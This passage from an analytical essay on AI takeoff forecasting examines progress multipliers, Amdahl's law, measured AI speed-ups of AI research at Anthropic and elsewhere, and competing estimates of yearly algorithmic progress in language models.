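Kokotajlo and Lifland base the SIAR multiplier on the survey of eight, in which the gap between the best and the median staff was 3.25x for research taste alone. An SIAR is by definition two such gaps above an SAR, and 3.25 × 3.25 is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The step to ASI is 1.25 times as large, which would raise the multiplier by a further factor of about 18. They reduce this factor to 8 to allow for diminishing returns and arrive at 2,000. The survey responses described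 only human ability, so these two values assume that taste remains as valuable above the human range as within it.

### Two versions of the company without AI

The human-only interval and the multiplier should both refer to the same company without AI, but they may not. The intervals assume that staff and hardware stay fixed. In the appendix on the multiplier, the company without AI has the staff and computing power it would have had if past growth had continued. It isn't entirely clear whether that growth continues after the SC arrives. If it does, dividing the interval by the multiplier combines a number based on years with fixed resources and a number based on years with growing resources.

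Suppose the larger company works 1.2 times as fast as the fixed one, and AI makes research 10 times as fast as the larger company. Research then runs at 12 times the pace of the fixed company, so a step that would take the fixed company 4 human-only years takes 0.33 years. Dividing 4 by 10 instead gives 0.4 years, so the mismatch makes takeoff look slower than the forecast's own assumptions imply.

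Ignoring staff growth causes only a small error in a takeoff lasting months. At Lifland's guess of 50% growth a year, staff would be 18% larger after 0.4 years, and the extra people would speed up research by less than 18%. The error becomes serious in slow takeoffs, since ten years of such growth would make the staff 58 times as large.

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the growing company to rule out gains from firing people, as in their milestone definitions. The evidence was not matched to either version. The pollsters asked researchers about their current work, while the interviewers asked people to assume that computing power would keep growing at its recent rate.

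### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, on which Newman based the objection he later withdrew, can be written as a formula. If AI speeds up a share p of the work s times and leaves the rest alone, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research as a whole can speed up by at most 10x, however fast the other 90% becomes. Critics of large speedup estimates cite gathering data from people as one such task.

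Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the way researchers divide their time today does not limit how much future research achieves. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would cap the gain at 2x. But if the AI's choices made each experiment three times as valuable, progress would be at least three times as fast, even with experiments taking as long to carry out as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect synthetic data to replace much of the data gathered from people.

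This reply is good for an AI with exceptional taste but weaker for an SC, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect to have the taste of a below-average OpenBrain researcher. If coding took half of researchers' time and became 100 times as fast, the total speedup would be only 1.98x by Amdahl's law. Coding would have to take 81% of their time for the total to reach 5x. The SC's multiplier therefore depends on the guessed gains from using chips better, and it affects the first step more than the other multipliers do.

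Something like this bottleneck has already appeared. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that as its Claude models wrote more code, human review became the constraint. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. AI might also take over code review, so the example is clearer evidence of a delay than of a permanent limit.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

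Forecasters can now draw on measurements as well as hypothetical questions, but the measurements are still poor. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, make a similar point and propose other metrics to track it.

Randomized trials would be the cleanest evidence. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, or worked 1.22 times as fast, and newly recruited developers took 4% less time. The confidence intervals for both groups include zero.

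These estimates are probably too low. In the second trial, 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used on each one. When METR (2026) surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble recording how long a task took. METR considers the result very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the experiment.

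Surveys give higher numbers, but the numbers depend on what the question asks. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Value is closer to what the progress multiplier measures, because speed also counts time saved on work that people would not have done without AI, such as building an elaborate dashboard. Even the value figures may be too high, because the lowest answers of any group came from METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first trial.

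Estimates based on transcripts of work with coding agents have the same problem. For seven of its technical staff in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5x to 13x on the tasks they did with an agent. METR treats those figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff had become.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates AI's role in the company's AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, or AL4, means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. At least 90% of the work reached AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based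 the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages and found no area that had reached AL5.

How much Claude speeds up research depends on more than its share of the work. If Claude finished the 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people spend time supervising it.

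The best estimate for a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It also examined training compute, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3x to 3x (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

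METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It gave little weight to Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Employees answered those polls with little thought, and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

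Anthropic's own estimates had been rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi reports that the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that accompanies the model, gave a speed-up of 1.5x or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The result surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

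There are good reasons to doubt the exact number. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. The benchmarks favor tasks with clear answers, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

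Public models show no such acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's unreleased models may be above that trend, or Anthropic may have sped up partly by catching up with competitors, which would not raise the best score.

METR's 2x compares two periods that both had AI help, and it includes gains from growing training compute, so it also isn't a progress multiplier. A rough conversion assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration and that growing compute still contributes the same amount as before, when it provided half of all progress. If the earlier rate was 1, progress now runs at 2 with AI and would run at 1.2 without it. Subtracting 0.5 for compute leaves 1.5 and 0.7 for algorithms, so the multiplier is about 2.1. The same calculation for METR's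 range gives 1.4 to 2.8.

Lifland recalled on the AXRP podcast that in *AI 2027*, AI speeds up algorithmic progress 1.5x by early 2026. The blogger thezvi thinks METR's result is several months ahead of the scenario. That seems plausible, but the multiplier would have to more than double again in five months to match the scenario's superhuman coder in March 2027.

### Why recent progress is no longer human-only progress

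Suppose Anthropic took one year, ending in October 2026, to achieve some improvement, and a forecaster records this as one year of human-only research. On METR's central figures, the company would have needed 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 years without AI's contribution to the acceleration. If the forecaster then divides the recorded year by a progress multiplier, they count AI's help twice, because it had already shortened that year. This would make takeoff look 1.67 times as fast as it should.

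Using slightly older data reduces the error but doesn't remove it. METR's survey respondents thought that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of METR's baseline period for Anthropic. That estimate may be too high, but a correction has to be based on some estimate, and researchers can no longer get a much better one from trials. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

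## How fast have AI algorithms improved?

AI contributed little to its own development before 2024, so the years up to 2023 best show how fast humans alone improved algorithms. Researchers have estimated the rate for that period in several ways and have since added estimates for 2023 to 2025. The estimates range from less than 2x to about 60x a year.

The length of a human-only interval depends heavily on which rate in this range is used. With training compute fixed, the tenfold gain would take 25 months at 3x a year but less than seven at 60x. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things, and the fastest ones measure a kind of progress that a takeoff model shouldn't use.

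### Image recognition

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick an old result and find out how little compute would reproduce it today. Ho and colleagues summarize two studies that did this for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented popular newer models to measure how much compute they needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, which is 1.7x a year, or a halving about every 15 months.

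Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical model to many image classifiers and found that the compute required for a given level of performance halved every 9 months. This is equivalent to a 2.5x efficiency gain each year, with an 80% interval equivalent to 1.8x to 6x, according to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. Hernandez and Brown's rate falls just outside this interval, although both studies cover the same task. Hernandez and Brown's method needs fewer assumptions, but it tracks only one level of performance, which was already easy to reach by the end of the period.

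### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues adapted Erdil and Besiroglu's approach for use on language models. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. They collected results from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They had enough information to use 231 models.

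They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it learned from:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. A bigger model or more text lowers the loss, with diminishing returns. To represent better algorithms, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with an effective size and an effective amount of data, which grow with the publication date even when the real quantities don't:

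effective N = N × e^(n × years) and effective D = D × e^(d × years)

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d and doubles every ln 2 / (n + d) years.

The fit can separate algorithms from scale because the models differ in both. If two models from the same year differ in size, the gap in their losses shows how much size affects loss. If two models have the same size and amount of data but appeared three years apart, the later one's lower loss counts as algorithmic progress in the equation. The fitted constants are the ones that best match all the models together.

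In the first version of the paper, n is about 0.06 and d about 0.9. A year of algorithmic progress therefore had nearly the same effect as training a 6% larger model on 2.5 times as much text. Together, these rates halve the compute requirement every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refit the equation to many random resamples of the data and report a median of 8.4 months.

The split between n and d is much less certain than their sum. Neither rate alone is statistically distinguishable from zero, but resamples that lower one tend to raise the other. The equation also cannot distinguish an algorithm that learns more from each sentence from a dataset with better sentences.

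A more basic difficulty is that algorithms improved while training runs grew. If nearly every model with new methods is also larger than its predecessors, the data contain few comparisons that could separate the two causes. The fit also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

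As a check, Ho and colleagues also looked directly at how much compute later models used to match three older ones. The compute needed halved every 6 months for GPT-2's level of performance, every 7 months for Gopher's and every 15 months for Megatron-LM's. The main estimate falls within this range, but the result depends heavily on which performance level a researcher picks.

The equation treats progress as a steady exponential, but some individual advances were large. Ho and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. This is the factor by which training compute would have had to rise to give the same benefit without the transformer. They put it at about 7x in the first version of the paper and nearly 10x in the second, the equivalent of almost two years of average progress. A forecaster who converts an average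 rate into a human-only interval of four years is assuming that advances like this will continue at the usual rate.

Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence that algorithmic progress sped up between 2012 and 2023, although their data could not rule out a modest change. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but they warn against taking that figure literally, because no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold and some improvements help only at certain scales. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to that growth.

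### Two versions, two intervals

Forecasters cite two different intervals for the study's estimate of the halving time. The first version gives 5 to 14 months, while the version Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gives 2 to 22 months. Both give a central estimate of about 8 months.

The main reason is that the two headline intervals describe different kinds of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variations of their equation. The first interval shows how much the estimate varies when they refit only their preferred equation. The second pools results from a range of equations, so it includes uncertainty about which one to use. The first version of the paper also contained a pooled result, based on the ten best equations, whose interval was already 1.5 to 17.6 months.

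Ho and colleagues also changed the data between versions. According to Anson Ho's review, the wider interval comes from updated data. The NeurIPS version shows the effect on the preferred equation:

| Version | Preferred equation | Pooled equations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) |
| NeurIPS | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |

The first row gives 95% intervals. In the second row, the preferred equation has a 90% interval, while Ho and colleagues label the pooled interval 90% in the abstract but 95% in the main text. With the new data, the preferred equation implies progress of 3.9x a year instead of 2.7x. Whitfill also found a bug in the code, but Ho says it made little difference.

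The wider interval is better for a takeoff forecast because nobody knows which equation is right. But the estimate becomes much less useful, because a tenfold gain takes about six years at a halving time of 22 months and less than seven months at a halving time of 2 months. Ho and colleagues doubt the extremely fast end of the range.

### From predicting text to passing tests

Loss doesn't directly measure what a model can do. It also leaves out post-training, in which developers teach a model that already predicts text to follow instructions, reason or use tools. Benchmarks measure these abilities, but each covers a narrow range of difficulty, so weak models all score near zero, and within a year or two the best models all score near the top.

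Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each of 179 models a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit 1,324 actual results. If one model beats a second on an easy test and loses to a third on a hard one, all three can be placed on the same scale even if they never all took the same test. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 0.56 units apart on this scale.

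They then related the score to training compute:

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's open LLaMA models. Models within a family differ in size but share a training method, so comparing them separates the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. The average k was 0.168. Holding k at that value gives b for other models, and among the most capable ones b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to match an old score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

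The range is 1x to 50x a year, and much of it comes from uncertainty about k, which is used to translate the whole dataset into a yearly rate. The estimate of k relies on only twelve models, four from each of three families. The LLaMA 2 models imply 4x a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models imply 20x. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the second figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

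Tracking the models with the highest b instead of those with the highest score raised the central estimate to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. The two groups differ because a company can reach the frontier of capability with mediocre algorithms if it spends enough on computing power.

### Cheaper copies and better models

All these rates measure how much less compute is needed to reproduce an old result. Takeoff models instead need an estimate of how much better a model could become with the same compute. A company with fixed hardware that is trying to build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) gains little from reproducing the AI it already has with less compute.

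In the equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues use, the upward gain is the yearly rise in b. Their central estimate is about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little more than half of the actual rise of 0.55 units a year at the frontier. Growth in training compute accounts for the rest.

The upward measure is also less sensitive to k. From the LLaMA 2 estimate to the LLaMA 3.1 estimate, the downward rate rises from 4x to 20x, but the upward gain rises only from 0.26 to 0.40 units. When extra compute adds little to the score, even a modest improvement in algorithms is equivalent to a very large increase in compute. A forecaster who sees "20x a year" might therefore expect far more capable models than the data support.

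Converting between the two directions works only if better algorithms shift the whole relationship between compute and capability by the same amount. Distillation from a larger model doesn't do this. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Measured downward, this looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. But the method requires an existing teacher, and it would not let a company with the same maximum training run build a model better than that teacher.

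A more direct upward comparison is between two models trained with about the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Ho's review converts this improvement to a rate of algorithmic progress between 2x and 5x a year. The comparison may overstate algorithmic progress, because gpt-oss-20b could have learned from larger models whose compute is not included in its total.

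### Catching up with the frontier

Catch-up algorithmic progress is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls once a company has shown that the ability is possible. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, measured it for models released from 2023 to 2025. He distinguishes it from progress at the frontier, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

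Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels five points apart, he identified the first model to reach the level and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before it. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach that level fell. The median across levels is a 16x reduction per year. An average weighted toward the levels he considered more reliable is 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

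The rates for individual levels run from 2x to 30,000x. The highest is for a score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and, Epoch AI estimates, used far less compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic advance in that week. His method counts the first model to reach each level, however much compute it used, and then counts only models that reach that level with less compute than any before them. Errors in the compute estimates add to the problem, because a model is more likely to look like a record if its compute has been underestimated.

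Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a coauthor of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments that most of the result came from Grok 3 and another model that used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher removed both and got 44x and 16x, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the method overstated progress because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models use much more compute on each answer, which the training compute total doesn't include.

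Scher and Shah turned out to disagree only slightly about catch-up. Scher's overall estimate is about 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. He predicted that the compute needed to match one efficient model from September 2025 would fall 20-fold in a year, while Shah predicted a fall of about 13-fold. Shah also agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up.

Scher deliberately counts distilled models, whereas Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to leave them out. Counting them makes sense when estimating how soon a small company or a terrorist group could train today's best model, since such groups could use every shortcut available to followers. Excluding them is better for estimating how long OpenBrain's human researchers would take to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to an SAR, because they would have no stronger model to copy.

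### The cost of running a model

Algorithmic progress can also be measured through prices. Scher reports that Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. They limited the data to open models to keep changes in competition from distorting the trend, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left an algorithmic gain of about 3x a year.

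The price of each token (the word fragments in which models read and write) fell much faster. Scher's median is 37x a year. But a model that reasons at length before answering may produce many more tokens, so a lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper. Scher compared two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it used so many more tokens.

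According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, it is a coincidence that Gundlach and colleagues found the same 3x as the NeurIPS version of Ho and colleagues' study. One study is about the cost of training a model, and the other is about the cost of running it. The cost of running a model has fallen mostly because companies distill their best models into small "mini" versions.

Reducing the compute needed to run an AI researcher matters in a takeoff, since a company that halves it can run twice as many on the same chips. But the human-only interval to an SAR or a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) depends mainly on making each copy more capable, rather than on adding copies.

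### Comparing the estimates

| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7x | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute, image recognition | to 2022 | 2.5x | 1.8x to 6x (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, first version | Training compute, predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.8x to 5.3x (95%) |
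| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version | The same, pooled over equations | 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute, benchmark scores of the most capable models | to 2025 | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | The same, for the models with the best algorithms | to 2025 | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Scher | Training compute, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16x or 57x | 2x to 200x (80%, around his overall estimate of 20x) |
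| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a benchmark score, without hardware gains | to 2025 | 3x | |

The ranges are not directly comparable because some are statistical intervals, some show how much the estimate changes when the researchers vary one assumption, and Scher's is a personal judgment. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that estimates of efficiency progress disagree by an order of magnitude, more than those of any other input to his takeoff model.

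The rise from about 3x in the older language-model data to 6x or more in the newer data could mean that progress accelerated, but the newer studies also measured progress with benchmarks instead of text prediction. Benchmarks capture gains from post-training that text prediction misses. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's review, early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, improved efficiency about tenfold on tests of science and mathematics. Developers can also raise benchmark scores by gathering data that resemble the tests. However, a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that includes some gains from post-training is only 3x, with an interval of 2x to 40x.

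After reviewing this evidence, Anson Ho put his best guess at 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says the guess might change from one day to the next. His estimate includes post-training, although hardly any companies publish how much compute they use for it.

Ho also finds his own guess hard to reconcile with how models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so 10x a year would make the newer model's methods nearly a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, though he isn't sure the numbers add up. He suspects that growing training runs also contributed by making some older ideas more valuable.

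If better data explain much of the gain, data were another input that grew along with staff and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold the number of researchers and the hardware fixed in their counterfactual but don't mention the data budget. A company would progress faster if it could buy more data each year than if its data budget were also fixed, so the same historical rate could support two different human-only intervals.

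A rate of 3x to 10x a year seems more defensible than Scher's 16x to 60x as a baseline for a takeoff model. The lower end has more evidence from the period before AI help, while the upper end gives more weight to post-training. Both figures describe companies that were expanding, so a forecaster would have to lower them for the fixed company in the counterfactual.

### Why faster overall progress is weaker evidence than it looks

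Epoch AI also uses the Rosetta Stone method to calculate its Capabilities Index, which tracks the best models over time on a different numerical scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the trend sped up in April 2024. The best score rose 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 units a year afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. This faster rise doesn't by itself show that the rate of algorithmic progress nearly doubled.

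The change itself is uncertain. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The real data also fell just short of their threshold of a twofold increase. Still, METR found a similar change in 2024, when the length of software tasks that AI can complete began doubling about every 4 months instead of about every 7.

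Even if the acceleration is real, the index doesn't separate better algorithms from more computing power. In the equation above, the yearly rise in the score is

k × ln(yearly growth in training compute) + yearly rise in b

A model's score can therefore rise faster because its developer expanded training compute more quickly, even if the rate of algorithmic progress stayed the same. But faster compute growth explains little of the change here. With k at 0.168, annual growth in training compute would have had to rise from 5x to about 37x to account for the whole change, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still estimates it at about 5x for the largest models.

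Most of the acceleration must therefore appear in b, but b contains everything that the training total leaves out. It includes better algorithms and better data, and also any post-training compute that Epoch AI could not count and the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer each question. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. (The fitted change comes a few months before the first of them, so either its date is imprecise or something else contributed.)

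A one-time advance could also look like a faster rate. Over the year and a half after April 2024, the faster trend added about 0.5 units more than the old one would have. At the same k, the tenfold gain from early reasoning models equals about 0.39 units, so that single invention could account for most of the difference. The comparison is rough because the tenfold figure comes from tests on which reasoning helps a great deal.

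But a single jump would not keep the trend steep for long, and Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since September 2024. Companies may have kept finding better ways to train reasoning models, or they may have kept putting more compute into training and running them. The index would look the same either way. A company with fixed hardware could keep finding better training methods, but it would soon run out of chips for adding more compute.

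## Would algorithms have improved as fast without growing computing power?

The estimates of 3x to 10x a year for algorithmic progress come from a period when the largest training runs grew about 5x a year. That growth could have sped up algorithmic progress in two ways. Some algorithms have a large advantage only in large training runs, so they become more valuable as companies spend more on training. Researchers also need computing power for experiments to find out which ideas work.

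Not every takeoff model includes these effects. Tadepalli, for example, leaves out limits from training compute and experiment compute to focus on when AI labor can replace human labor.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model at a time to see how much it contributes. They measured how much more compute a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach the same loss with an older component.

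No single component saved as much as half of the compute. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) gave 1.67x, and a better way of representing word order gave 1.44x.

The gains also overlapped. The researchers compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7x advantage for the transformer, but the measured advantage was only 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore makes each part look more important than it was.

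A gain of 7.9x is far short of 22,000x, so they next tested how each design responds to more compute. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each design:

loss above the minimum = A / C^α

C is training compute, and the minimum is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9x at a fairly high loss and 29x at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach.

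Most other changes helped about equally at every scale. The exception was a correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Influential advice from 2020 favored bigger models too strongly, and a 2022 study by Google DeepMind, known as Chinchilla, showed that model size and the amount of text should grow together. The correction helps more as training runs get larger.

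Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all of this to the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the logarithmic gain. The total is about 2.1x a year, compared with the 2.83x that Ho and colleagues found. The remaining gap of 6.5x could come from better data, inventions that Gundlach and colleagues didn't count, or errors in the extrapolation.

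### Progress relative to which algorithm?

If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm researchers compare it with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. They assume this design is twice as efficient as an ordinary "dense" transformer at any scale. Every model in the series has the same design, but each uses more compute than the last.

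Compared with an LSTM, these models improve by about 63% a year even though nobody invents anything new, because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs grow. It is equally correct to say that they improve by 0% a year compared with a dense transformer, since they are always twice as efficient as one.

An estimate of a human-only interval should use OpenBrain's current algorithms as the baseline. The company already has the transformer's full advantage at its own scale. Without larger training runs, that advantage stops growing, and its algorithms improve only when its researchers find something new.

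### How reliable is the extrapolation?

Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic because it extends results from small models across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The total gain is also very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues vary that difference by 25% in either direction, holding the result measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range.

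The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found little research on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly.

But they may have underestimated scale dependence elsewhere. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20x gain at 10^20 FLOP, instead of a constant 2x.

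Training models to reason may depend on scale too. This training rewards a model for correct answers, so a model that almost never gets one right learns little from it. Forethought thinks strong scale dependence is likely here but knows of no experiment that measures it. The study by Gundlach and colleagues stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

### Better data as another explanation

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data account for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He bases this on his own experience and says he doesn't present detailed evidence.

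In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea using a public collection of text and a published model recipe (a design with its training settings) for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text made training 12.0x as efficient, while switching recipes over the same period made it only 3.7x as efficient.

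Together, the new text and recipe improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44x, so the compute savings overlap, much as they did in the ablations. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding the two effects predicts most of the variation in benchmark scores.

These results conflict less with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they seem to, because the 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which is already a transformer. The comparison therefore leaves out the largest change in the table above. Both studies suggest that improvements to the model itself were modest once developers had the transformer.

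Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think the most important improvements to models made larger training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Their small experiments would capture almost none of this benefit.

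If data explain much of past progress, a fixed number of chips is less of an obstacle. Researchers can select better text without a larger training run, and they can often test the selection on small models. But most of the collections Patel and Han used are selections from the same web crawl, and filtering can improve a fixed body of text only so much. A company would eventually need to buy new data or generate it with AI.

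### Companies choose how much compute to use

Past data can also mislead because companies choose how much compute and text to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this could distort the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most text, their models have a low loss for both reasons. The equation then attributes the whole advantage to the text and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a company with much better algorithms may not bother to collect more text, because its model is already the best. This makes text look less useful than it is, so the equation overestimates algorithmic progress.

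In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when better algorithms tended to be used with more text (a correlation of 0.5), and as 93% when they tended to be used with less (a correlation of −0.5). The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed companies differ.

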